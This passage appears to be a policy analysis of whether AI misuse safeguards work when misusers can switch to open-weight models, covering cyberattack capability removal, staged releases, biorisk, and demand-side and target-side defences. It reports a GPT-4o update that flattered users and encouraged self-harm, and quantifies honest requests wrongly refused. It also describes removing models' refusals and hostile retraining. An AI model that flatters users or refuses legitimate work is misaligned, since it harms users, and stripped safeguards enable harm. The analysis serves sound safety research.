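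Moonshot then compared the released model with a version that had received the full training. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the software's defenses switched on. Each version got the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives results for two other open-weight models.

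| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The score rose by 57 points from K3 to the fully trained K3.1 Pro, and removing the security material reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. Most of the improvement must have come from better general ability or from security material that wasn't removed. A year earlier, OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b had similarly found that extra training on hacking challenges barely helped the model, because it mostly failed at general skills such as managing its time and using its tools.

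A persistent user can regain some of the 9.5 points by trying again. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the scores after three attempts would imply a chance of about 54 percent per attempt for the fully trained model and 42 percent for the released one. A fourth attempt would then raise the released model's score to 89 percent. This overstates the gain, because some tasks are probably beyond the model however often it tries.

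DeepSeek V4.1-Flash reduces the benefit further. If Moonshot had published its fully trained model, the best of these open-weight models would solve 90.5 percent of the tasks. Because it didn't, the best is DeepSeek's, which solves 85.7 percent. Moonshot's decision lowered its own model's score by 9.5 points, but it lowered the best score available to attackers who know both models by at most 4.8 points.

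The safeguards appear to reduce programming ability only slightly. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5. But nobody has published the fully trained version's score on that test, so the loss in ordinary coding ability is unknown. Defenders also lose some useful ability, since security teams use the same skill to find out which flaws in their systems are dangerous.

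Moonshot said it wanted only to avoid pushing forward what freely available models can do. It argued that the ability should spread gradually and that open access helps people who check old code. By that standard the removal did what Moonshot intended, though DeepSeek had already established what such models can do. Moonshot also published a score with and without the safeguard, which may be more useful than the 9.5 points. Evaluators need that comparison to estimate $r$, and developers almost never provide it.

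### Releasing a model in stages

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can first offer the model as a hosted service. During that stage, the developer has all of a closed developer's controls. It can watch for unexpected uses and let outsiders test the model. It can also add protections or cancel the release, which it can't do once people have downloaded the weights.

The Chinese developers now delay releasing weights for short periods. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company put the model on its own service on October 23 and promised the weights by November 4, twelve days later. Kimi K3 had an eleven-day gap in July, and Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. At the earlier invented figure of \$6 million of harm avoided per month, a twelve-day delay avoids about \$2.4 million of harm. Most of the value has to come from what the developer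 learns and does before releasing the weights.

Kimi K3 is the clearest example of test results not changing a release. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested the model before its weights were released and found that its safeguards did little, but TechInformed reports that Moonshot went on to publish the weights. K3 trailed the best closed US models, which may have been reason enough to go ahead. But a stage before release only protects people if the developer is willing to change its plan, and promising a release date makes that harder.

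A staged release leaves the finished model's abilities unchanged, but it delays access for people who need to run the model on their own machines, such as hospitals with private records or researchers who study a model's internal workings.

Engineers have proposed ways for developers to keep some control over a model after releasing it. A developer could keep a few layers on its own servers, so that nobody else can run the whole model alone. This slows the model down, because the two parts must exchange data for every word, and attackers have found it easy to reconstruct small hidden parts of small models. A developer could also lock the model to particular hardware, or encrypt it so that it works only on inputs the developer has prepared. Such encryption can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

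### Biological weapons

Partly effective safeguards on open-weight models are most useful against biological weapons, because few people want to make such weapons, few users of a general-purpose model need the knowledge involved, and a single successful attack could kill a very large number of people.

The arithmetic of repeated attempts also differs from hacking. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

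$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^k \approx kp \quad \text{when } kp \text{ is small}$$

Kimi K3.1 Pro solves most hacking tasks within three attempts, so $P$ is already close to its limit and a moderate cut in $p$ hardly changes it. A novice trying to make a biological weapon will almost certainly fail, so halving $p$ halves the danger. The novice could offset this by making twice as many attempts, but that would take months more laboratory work and give other people more chances to notice.

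Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people a year seriously try to use a strong closed model for this. Without safeguards, each would have one chance in 10,000 of causing an outbreak that kills a million people, for a total of 1,000 expected deaths. The closed model's safeguards block all ten, but six of them ($d$ = 0.6) turn to an open-weight model that is nearly as good ($s$ = 0.9). The safeguards therefore prevent 1,000 × (1 − 0.54), or 460 expected deaths. If the developer of the open-weight model had filtered its data well enough to halve $s$, the figure would be 730. The filter would prevent another 270 expected deaths a year, though it affects only six people.

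Nobody could confirm this by counting outbreaks. In the example, the yearly chance of one caused by the six falls from about 1 in 1,900 to 1 in 3,700, so almost every year would pass without one at either rate. An evaluator has to rely on tests of what someone can do with the model after removing its safeguards.

OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least \$1 million, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to refuse almost no unsafe requests, which did not reduce its general ability. Then they trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser and specialist data. They compared the result with three existing open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

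| Test | What it measures | Altered gpt-oss-120b against the other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biorisk Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that people rarely write down | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about biological threats | No clear difference from any of the three |
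| TroubleshootingBench | Working out why an experiment failed | Clearly better |

The altered model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on the first test and lower on the other three. It beat the human experts on the long written answers but did much worse than they did at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four further tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

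OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two findings about biology that contributed to the company's decision to publish the weights. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that an attacker could not bring gpt-oss-120b up to the company's "High" level, at which it would meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, and found that another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level on most tests.

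OpenAI didn't retrain the rival models for biology, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them and overstated how much more an attacker could do with gpt-oss-120b. But other gaps in the study make gpt-oss-120b look safer than it may be. The researchers never tried adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data, though they say this might have made the model more capable. Most of the tests also used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous work.

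The answer to the second question depends on a moving baseline, a weakness that Wallace and colleagues point out. They also expected that even small open-weight models might reach the High level if progress continued. Their findings describe the models of August 2025, and the open-weight models of late 2026 are much stronger.

Few other developers have published anything comparable. *Open Technical Problems*, from March 2026, identified only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against hostile retraining before release. Moonshot's later figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro measure the model as released, so they don't show how much hacking skill someone could restore by training it on the material Moonshot removed.

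### Old copies, other developers and hosting sites

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. UK AISI notes that a developer can still slow a model's spread by halting downloads, and can make it obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. But people who misuse the model will switch only if the replacement is better for their purpose.

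Copies of older models set a lower limit on $r$, because a blocked user can switch to the best unfiltered model already published, however well a developer filters its next one. Filtering can therefore only withhold abilities that open-weight models don't yet have, so it helps most when a developer starts before its models become dangerous.

Every developer near the frontier also has to take part. Suppose five companies can each build an equally capable open-weight model, and each is 80 percent likely to filter it well. The chance that all five do is only 33 percent, and one poorly filtered model is enough for misusers. The companies work under different countries' laws, and they compete partly on how good their models are at science and programming, which gives each a reason to filter less than the others.

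Hosting sites could slow the spread of altered copies, because most people get open-weight models from a few places. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorized access or write malicious code. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that the site applied this rule unevenly. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its publisher had advertised for offensive hacking. In November the same publisher still had another version of GLM-5.3 on the site with most of its refusals removed, and was advertising an unrestricted Kimi K3.1 about a week after Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. Another publisher's version of GLM-5.3, described as built for offensive security work, was also still up. Hugging Face didn't answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one and not the others.

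The rule is hard to apply because it depends on what a model is for. A publisher who removes a model's safeguards may not have designed it for crime. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process only "turns a model into an answering machine". But if a site mainly removes models that advertise an illegal use, publishers can keep the same model online by changing its description.

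Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, acknowledges that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but distinguishes this from distributing models with the safeguards already removed to everyone. Taking down those models would make it harder for novices and casual users who can't make their own to get started, but wouldn't hinder professionals. This would be worthwhile in biology, where novices' lack of skill is a large part of what protects everyone else.

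To do this, a site would need a test that doesn't depend on the model's description. It could ask each model a fixed set of clearly criminal questions and remove those that answer, though many unaltered models would also fail. It could also trace altered copies back to their originals. Researchers have had some success in working out a model's ancestry from its parameters alone, and a site could use this method to find copies of a model that its developer had withdrawn. People can get around both methods with some effort, and they can share the file elsewhere.

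## Reduce demand and protect targets

Once someone has an unguarded model on their own computer, its developer and hosting sites can do little about how they use it. Doctors faced a similar problem when people moved from OxyContin to heroin, but some medicines help whichever opioid a person takes. Methadone and buprenorphine are long-acting opioids that patients take under medical supervision to prevent withdrawal and reduce craving. Naloxone reverses an overdose within minutes if somebody nearby has a dose, though it does not affect how much people use.

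### Treatment and naloxone

People die at less than half the rate while taking methadone or buprenorphine as they do outside treatment, according to a systematic review cited in *Suboxone*, a history of one buprenorphine brand. The gap is smaller in records from New South Wales, Australia, for 2012 to 2018. *Mortality during and after specialist alcohol and other drug treatment* reports 0.84 deaths per 100 patients per year during treatment, 31 percent lower than the 1.21 afterwards. Patients who stay in treatment probably differ from those who leave, so the medicine may not explain the whole gap. In the same records, people who were assessed but not treated had an even lower death rate, 0.72, though this is based on only 25 deaths.

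Treatment protects people only while they take it, and many stop early. *Methadone vs Buprenorphine-Naloxone in Opioid Overdose Survivors* followed people who began treatment within a year of an overdose. Of the 2,605 who stopped buprenorphine, 30 overdosed between the second and fifth day after their last dose, as did 22 of the 2,577 who stopped methadone.

The most quoted figure for naloxone is a survival rate. *Effectiveness of naloxone distribution in community settings to reduce opioid overdose deaths* (Fischer, Asher and colleagues, 2025) pooled 41 studies with more than 10,000 uses of the drug. When programs had given naloxone to people who use drugs, 98.3 percent of the overdose victims treated with it survived. Most people survive an opioid overdose anyway, so death rates across whole communities are better evidence. In 19 Massachusetts communities, overdose deaths were 27 percent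 lower where programs had trained some residents to use naloxone and 46 percent lower where they had trained more.

Very little of this was in place when Purdue switched its shipments to the new pill, which it did within a week. The measures that might have protected the people who moved to heroin arrived years later. *Overdose rescues by trained and untrained participants and change in opioid use* reports that US programs had trained just over 50,000 people to respond to overdoses between 1996 and 2010, while about 510,000 Americans were misusing OxyContin in a typical month of 2009. The Food and Drug Administration had approved naloxone in 1971, but at first only emergency staff could use it, and only by injection. According to *Treatment and Prevention of Opioid Use Disorder*, an automatic injector for the public came in 2014 and a nasal spray in 2015. US doctors also needed special permission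 to prescribe buprenorphine for addiction, and each could treat no more than 30 patients in the first year and 100 after that. Only licensed clinics could provide methadone for addiction.

### Fewer attempts, or less harm from each

Treatment and naloxone reduce harm in different ways, and the difference carries over to AI. If misusers make $A_j$ attempts with tool $j$, and each does an average harm of $h_j$, then total harm is

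$$R = \sum_j A_j h_j$$

A product-level safeguard lowers $A$ for one tool and raises it for some others. A demand-side measure, such as addiction treatment, lowers $A$ for all of them, and a protective measure, such as naloxone, lowers $h$ for all of them. Naloxone would have saved people who overdosed on pills as well as heroin, so it might not have changed the severity ratio, but it would have reduced the deaths that remained after people switched.

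In the earlier invented example with good substitutes, a safeguard cut harm from 1,900 units to 1,440, a reduction of 460. Suppose a bank or software company made one attempt in four fail, whatever tool the attacker used. That alone would prevent 475 units. Combined with the safeguard, it would prevent 820, which is 360 more than the safeguard alone. A better open-weight model would remove much of the safeguard's benefit, but it would weaken the target's protection only if it also helped attackers get past it.

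Protecting targets can also displace misuse, because attackers can change targets instead of tools. Guerette and Bowers found signs of this in a third of the checks for it. When one bank tightens its controls, fraudsters may move to one that hasn't, so a measure that covers most possible targets is worth more than its effect at any one of them suggests.

### Advertisements against takedowns

Police have tested ways to reduce demand for denial-of-service attacks, an older online crime that doesn't require AI. The attacker floods a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Services called booters sell these attacks for \$10 to \$20 a month, often to teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. The customers need no technical skill, so they are reasonably comparable to beginners who rely on an AI model.

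From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google search adverts warning these customers that the attacks were illegal. Anyone in the UK who searched for terms related to booters could see them. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues counted attacks using decoy servers that booters unwittingly used, and compared the UK with the US, where the adverts didn't run. On a scale that sets both countries to 100 in June 2016, the slope of the UK trend fell from 3.2 during 2017 to −0.1 during the campaign, while the US slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. UK attacks began to climb again in August, about two months after the adverts ended.

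The adverts stopped the growth in attacks but did not reduce their number. Collier and colleagues infer that the adverts kept new customers out but had little effect on existing ones, and they don't think fear of punishment explains this. Many people in booter communities believed that buying an attack was harmless and more or less legal, and the adverts contradicted that belief at the moment a newcomer was looking for a seller.

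Police were also closing booters during these years. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) measured two later rounds of closures, whose targets they had helped the police choose. The fourth column of the table multiplies each drop by its length to give the number of weeks of ordinary attacks that the action prevented.

| Action | Drop in attacks worldwide | Duration | Weeks of attacks prevented | Source |
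|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 | Collier and colleagues |
| Court sentences a man linked to the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 | Collier and colleagues |
| Police seize Webstresser, the biggest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 | Collier and colleagues |
| Court sentences a maker of the Mirai attack software, alongside other events, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 | Collier and colleagues |
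| FBI seizes 15 web addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 | Collier and colleagues |
| Police seize 49 web addresses, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks | 1.2–2.4 | Vu and colleagues |
| Police seize 13 more, May 2023 | No clear change | – | – | Vu and colleagues |

The December 2022 action took down about half of all working booters, but the number of attacks had fully recovered by February. Even the six-week drop may be partly seasonal, since attacks often fall around Christmas. More than half of the seized sites came back under new addresses, typically within a day, but they drew 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors than before. Since attacks still recovered, buyers must have found other sellers or other methods. Vu and colleagues conclude that cutting supply may not be enough while demand persists.

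The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds and their effect lasted longer than that of any takedown, but police elsewhere have had trouble repeating this result. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, evaluated seven campaigns in six European countries in 2021 and 2022, using similar countries without adverts for comparison. They found no significant effect in five of the seven. Attacks fell by 36 percent in Portugal and rose by 30 percent during one of the Dutch campaigns. Moneva and Leukfeldt also point out that the NCA was visiting suspected customers at home during the British campaign, so the adverts may not explain all of its effect.

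This is weaker evidence against adverts than it looks, because the researchers could record only the country an attack hit, not the country of the person who bought it. Records from one booter suggest that people in the Netherlands ordered about 48 percent of the attacks on Dutch targets. A campaign that persuaded half of all Dutch customers to stop would cut attacks on Dutch targets by only about 24 percent. In Denmark, even a 27 percent fall in attacks was not statistically significant. The study could have missed the effect of a very successful campaign, so adverts remain a cheap measure with one good result and no reliable estimate of their effect.

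### The warning on Pornhub

Since early 2021, people in the UK who search Pornhub for terms linked to child sexual abuse have seen a warning that the material is illegal. In March 2022 the site added a chatbot with prepared replies that offers to put them in touch with Stop It Now, an anonymous counseling service. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *reThink chatbot evaluation*, the trigger list has more than 28,000 banned terms in many languages.

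*reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) followed the project until August 2023. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times. Users asked it for more information or for Stop It Now's services 1,656 times, about once in every 1,700 appearances, and clicked through to the service's website 490 times. The counselors identified 46 people who had called or written after seeing it. Searches that triggered the warning fell by a statistically significant amount over the period, and most sessions that included such a search included only one.

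The data can't establish that the warning caused the fall in searches, though Scanlan and colleagues call it a clear deterrence effect. Their search figures begin months after the warning first appeared, so there is no earlier count to compare them with, and the study had no comparison country. Users may also have learned to avoid the banned terms or gone to a different website, and either would lower Pornhub's count without reducing the total number of searches for such material. An AI company's count of refusals could likewise fall because users reworded their requests or switched to another model, without any drop in attempted misuse.

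Moneva and Leukfeldt summarize several randomized experiments on warnings. In one, some of the warnings halved the number of visits to a website offering "barely legal" pornography. In others, researchers put warning banners on decoy computers that hackers broke into. The banners did not reduce the number of break-ins, though they seem to have shortened them. The results may differ because someone about to open a dubious website may still be hesitating, while hackers who have already got into a computer have presumably made up their minds.

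AI companies can put such a warning in a model's refusals. When a model refuses to undress a photograph of a classmate, its reply can include a warning that making the picture may be a crime and information on where to get help. This takes little effort and reaches the people who might switch to another tool. If one in ten of those who would have switched gave up instead, the displacement share would fall by a tenth, for example from 0.20 to 0.18.

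### Reaching someone offline

This kind of warning can't appear while someone is using a model offline, because no company is running the model for them. It has to reach them earlier, when they search for a tool, when a chatbot refuses their request or when they open the download page. If it persuades them not to commit the crime, they won't switch to another tool to commit it.

Search adverts would miss many of these people, since most visitors to the big nudify sites don't arrive through a search engine. But first-time visitors are probably more likely to search, and they are the ones the British adverts seem to have influenced. Police can also ask search engines to remove the sites. The NCA sent Google at least 25 such requests about booters between April and August 2024, and Vu and colleagues report that booters have almost vanished from search results.

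The NCA also ran fake booters. When someone registered, a page told them about the police operation and the law. The sites drew about 7,000 visits in two months, and interest faded after roughly a week. Their larger purpose was to make customers suspect that any booter might belong to the police. Police could do the same with nudify websites and criminal chatbots, where a customer has to trust a seller, although Vu and colleagues note that such deception raises questions about entrapment. The tactic would be much less useful against models that people download from a well-known public site and run themselves.

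### Laws on deepfakes and abuse-image tools

Warning people that something is illegal requires a law against it, and laws differ on whether they cover a picture that someone makes at home. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes publishing a sexual image without consent or threatening to do so, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of children. It does not cover an image of an adult that its maker never shares or threatens to share. In England and Wales, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes further and makes it an offense to create such an image of an adult or to ask someone else to.

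In 2025 the British government also proposed making it a crime to possess, make or distribute an AI tool designed to produce child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Such a law lets police act when they find the tool, even if it was never shared and they find no images. However, the law depends on what the tool is for, which hosting sites also have difficulty judging with altered models. An add-on trained on abuse images clearly fits, but a general-purpose image model with its refusals removed may not.

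So far there is little sign that the deepfake laws deter anyone. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that activity on deepfake forums rose after Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but it was too early to expect any effect from convictions. Collier and colleagues studied court cases against booter operators over a longer period and found no consistent effect. They also cite research in which news of harsh sentences was associated with higher sales in online drug markets.

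The booter case suggests that making people aware of a law deters them more than passing it does. Denial-of-service attacks were already illegal in most countries when the NCA began to advertise, but many customers didn't know or didn't believe it. Vu and colleagues compared recent forum discussions with those of five years earlier and found that members now worried more about arrest and seldom described booters as legal. This change took years of seizures, home visits and police posts on the forums. If deepfake laws work the same way, they should most deter casual makers of sexual images, many of whom may not think of it as a crime, while committed offenders already know that it is.

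### Protecting the target

Most AI misuse causes harm only when it reaches something outside the model, such as a company's network, a bank account or a laboratory. Someone defending one of these targets doesn't need to know which model the attacker used, or whether they used one.

Patching, or repairing known software flaws, is the most general of these protections. It works against attackers who use closed models, unguarded models or no AI at all. As Sanabria argued, most criminals still make money from flaws that are years old, so a small company that installs its updates removes much of its risk. In 2021 the US cybersecurity agency ordered federal civilian agencies to fix flaws that attackers were known to be using, usually within two weeks of each flaw being listed. Two weeks now looks slow, given that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks in under 48 hours. Patching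 may also protect less against stronger models, which may find flaws that nobody has repaired yet. Some equipment, such as old hospital machines, can't be updated at all.

Screening DNA orders protects against biological weapons in a similar way. Someone who gets good instructions from a model still needs the material, and a company that sells made-to-order DNA can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who is buying. In the earlier invented example, 540 expected deaths a year remained after a closed model had blocked all ten would-be attackers and six had switched to another model. If all six needed to order DNA and screening stopped half of them, it would prevent 270 of those deaths, as many as the filter on the open-weight model did. Screening would also stop people who had used no AI.

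But a buyer can look for a company that doesn't check, so one careless seller can undermine the others' screening, just as one careless developer of open-weight models can undermine other developers' safeguards. The buyer could also split an order between companies, or use a biological design tool to alter a sequence so that it no longer resembles the original. Regulators can respond by requiring every seller to screen orders and share information about suspicious ones.

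Only one of the two kinds of payment control works whichever model a criminal uses. The other kind cuts off the seller of a tool. After PayPal closed the accounts of booters, only 11 percent of customers who had paid one booter, vDOS, through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to a study that Collier and colleagues cite. The others may have quit or gone to a rival, and vDOS probably stayed profitable until police arrested its operators. Nudify websites that charge by the image would be vulnerable to the same treatment, but someone who runs a free model on his own computer makes no payment to block.

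The other form protects the victim's money. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of bank-transfer fraud up to £85,000, with the victim's bank and the fraudster's bank each paying half. Both banks now have a reason to question a suspicious transfer or close the account that receives it, whoever or whatever wrote the scam email. Refunds alone only move the loss from victims to banks, but the rule reduces total harm if it leads banks to stop more of these payments.

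Quick removal of sexual images also works however they were made. The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove an image after a valid request. Stop NCII uses software on the victim's device to turn the picture into a digital fingerprint, which participating platforms use to find copies without receiving the original. Removal limits how many people see an image, and it may make people less likely to create one to humiliate a woman in front of her followers. It does nothing about pictures in private chats or on forums that ignore requests, and an existing fingerprint won't match a newly generated image.

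### The case for resilience, and against it

Measures like these build resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and adapt to it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They favor a broad set of defenses, of which making models safe is only one part, and say that resilience, "the most neglected component today", must become central.

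Kapoor and Narayanan give the argument in more detail in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They argue that restrictions can hold back a dangerous ability for a few months at most, because open-weight models exist and closed ones are easy to access. Restrictions are also brittle because they rely on a single barrier. If someone finds a much cheaper way to train models, that barrier fails everywhere at once, and the damage is worse if nobody has prepared. Maintaining the barrier would require ever stricter controls, such as licenses for new models and bans on publishing weights.

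Their main precedent is the internet, which made new attacks possible, such as worms (programs that spread by themselves from one computer to the next). Governments didn't restrict access to computers in response. Software companies paid people to report flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and tested their code automatically. Anyone could download the testing tools, which could find flaws on a scale no human could match, but defenders gained more because they knew their own systems better.

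Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the same history includes a period when teenagers could take major online stores offline. Society could learn from those attacks because the damage was limited, but nobody can count on that with an engineered disease.

Resilience is also expensive, and people who didn't build the models pay for it. A hospital, for example, might have to replace its equipment because somebody published a hacking model. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that AI companies bear no cost, but the hospital might disagree. Some of the industry's money could help. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed \$25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI".

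Protecting targets can also increase surveillance. People use an unguarded model in private, so monitoring moves to services that everyone uses. Suppose one bank payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, and a check catches 80 percent of the frauds but wrongly stops 1 percent of honest payments. Out of a million payments, it would stop 80 frauds and about 10,000 honest transfers, or about 125 honest transfers for every fraud. Banks can sort that out with a phone call. Similar checks on private messages or web searches would mean a company or the police looking through the lives of thousands of innocent people, which is a reason to prefer measures like patching that don't require monitoring anyone.

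The hardest obstacle is that institutions are slow, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. A president can restrict a model with one order, while resilience requires laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they don't think the US government is good at that. Their wider view of AI also weakens their case. If organizations change more slowly than models improve, hospitals and power companies will still be upgrading their defenses when the next unguarded model arrives. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to the most advanced models may help in the short run, and that defenders can use the extra time. They therefore disagree with supporters of restriction mostly about priorities, since a few months of delay do little for a hospital with no budget for repairs.

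## Decide whether to keep a safeguard, and check the result

A safeguard costs money and turns away some people who meant no harm. After estimating how many misusers switch and how good their substitutes are, an evaluator has to weigh the harm avoided against both drawbacks.

### What honest users pay

Suppose people send a model 10 million requests a month of the kind that a fraud filter checks, and one in 10,000 comes from a fraudster. The filter stops 900 of the 1,000 fraudulent requests. It also wrongly refuses one honest request in 1,000, or about 10,000 in all, which is 11 for every fraudulent request it stops. If $M$ is the number of honest requests refused and $c$ is the average cost of each refusal to the user, the net benefit is

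$$B = Nh(1 - ds) - Mc$$

Let $h$ be \$50, as in the earlier fraud example, and let $c$ be \$1 for the time it takes to reword a request. The refusals then cost honest users \$10,000 a month. If $d \cdot s$ is 0.3, the filter avoids \$31,500 of harm and is clearly worth having. If $d \cdot s$ is 0.8, it avoids only \$9,000 and does slightly more damage than good. The two balance when

$$ds = 1 - \frac{Mc}{Nh} = 1 - \frac{10{,}000}{45{,}000} \approx 0.78$$

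An average loss of \$1 includes some much larger losses. While Hugging Face was investigating a break-in, the US models refused to help, so it turned to GLM-5.2. Like misusers, honest users have little reason to switch back once they have set up an open-weight model.

Honest users who leave may also make the substitutes more useful to misusers. Powell and Pacula argued that people who gave up OxyContin enlarged the illegal market, and that dealers then changed what they sold. Lawful users of unguarded models write installation guides, answer beginners' questions and pay hosting companies, which also helps misusers. If this help raised $d \cdot s$ from 0.3 to 0.4, the filter in the example would prevent \$4,500 less harm each month. Nobody has measured the effect, and it could be tiny.

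Safeguards also use computing power. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring its own research models for misbehavior takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models' work. A company that monitored its customers that closely would have to pass the cost on.

Often the best remedy is to refuse fewer honest people. If the filter wrongly refused one honest request in 5,000, the cost would fall to \$2,000 a month, and the filter would be worth keeping even if $d \cdot s$ were 0.8. Developers can also exempt people they have checked. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, allows trusted users to bypass the filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons.

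### Keep, tighten, retarget or relax

An evaluator can recommend keeping a safeguard as it is, tightening it, relaxing it, or retargeting it. Tightening means making it harder to get past, even if it refuses more honest users. Relaxing means refusing less. Retargeting means moving the effort to where it will do more, such as from broad refusals to closing repeat offenders' accounts, or from restricting the model to protecting the people and companies under attack.

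The table gives a starting choice for each combination of substitute, misuser and harm. "High" harm is serious and hard to undo for whoever suffers it. The choices are judgments and assume a strong closed model in December 2026.

| Substitute | Misusers | Harm | Example | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Casual | High | A novice asks how to grow a dangerous virus | Tighten | Most can't get the same help elsewhere |
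| Poor | Committed | High | A gang wants a new way to break into well-defended software | Tighten while the lead lasts | Defenders can use the time |
| Poor | Casual | Low | A teenager wants a cheat for a well-protected online game | Keep | It works, but the harm doesn't justify refusing more honest users |
| Poor | Committed | Low | Someone wants to sell such cheats | Keep until a substitute catches up | The sellers will then switch |
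| Good | Casual | High | A student asks for a fake nude of a classmate | Keep, and add a warning | Most won't look for another tool |
| Good | Committed | High | A gang extorts small companies through old software flaws | Retarget | Refusals barely slow it, while bans and patching may |
| Good | Casual | Low | Someone wants a cruel message for a former partner | Relax | Refusals also catch novelists and comedians |
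| Good | Committed | Low | A spammer wants advertising copy | Relax | Any model can write it |

A harm can move to a different row even if the developer changes nothing. For example, requests for help attacking Firefox moved to a row with a good substitute once GLM-5.3 could provide that help, while requests about Chrome stayed in the same row.

Extreme harms are an exception to the advice on good substitutes. In the earlier example of biological weapons, an unprotected closed model would lead to 1,000 expected deaths a year. Even if $d \cdot s$ were as high as 0.95, safeguards would still prevent 50 of them. They would also hinder honest virologists, but vetted access would hinder them much less than a refusal, so it is a better answer than relaxing the safeguard for everyone.

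Most safeguards apply to both casual and committed users, but these two labels are crude. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes describing misusers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organization, infrastructure, money and how long they can wait. A determined person with no technical skill may be as easy to stop as a casual user if the substitute is hard to set up, but belongs with the committed users once someone publishes an easy version.

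Relaxing a safeguard does not undo all the effects of adding it. Some people who left have already set up another model and will stay with it. The relaxed model will also answer casual users who would never have looked for a substitute. A few committed misusers may return to a service where the developer can watch them. That would be a gain, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that many will return.

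### What companies say about their rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) already includes a version of the substitution argument. The framework deals with harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars. Its "Marginal risk" clause covers the case where a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". To do so, it must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

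In ordinary reviews, OpenAI's safety advisers also consider the risk from other companies' models, and the protections on them, when deciding whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The framework does not repeat the three conditions for these reviews, so a rival model with weaker safeguards could affect the decision on a new model without OpenAI announcing an adjustment.

The clause may change, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company was still using the framework on September 1, when its *Path to Astra* rated a model "Critical", the highest level, for hacking ability.

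Anthropic's policy has changed more, and in a different way. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from its recommendations for the whole industry. It lists these recommendations but states that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

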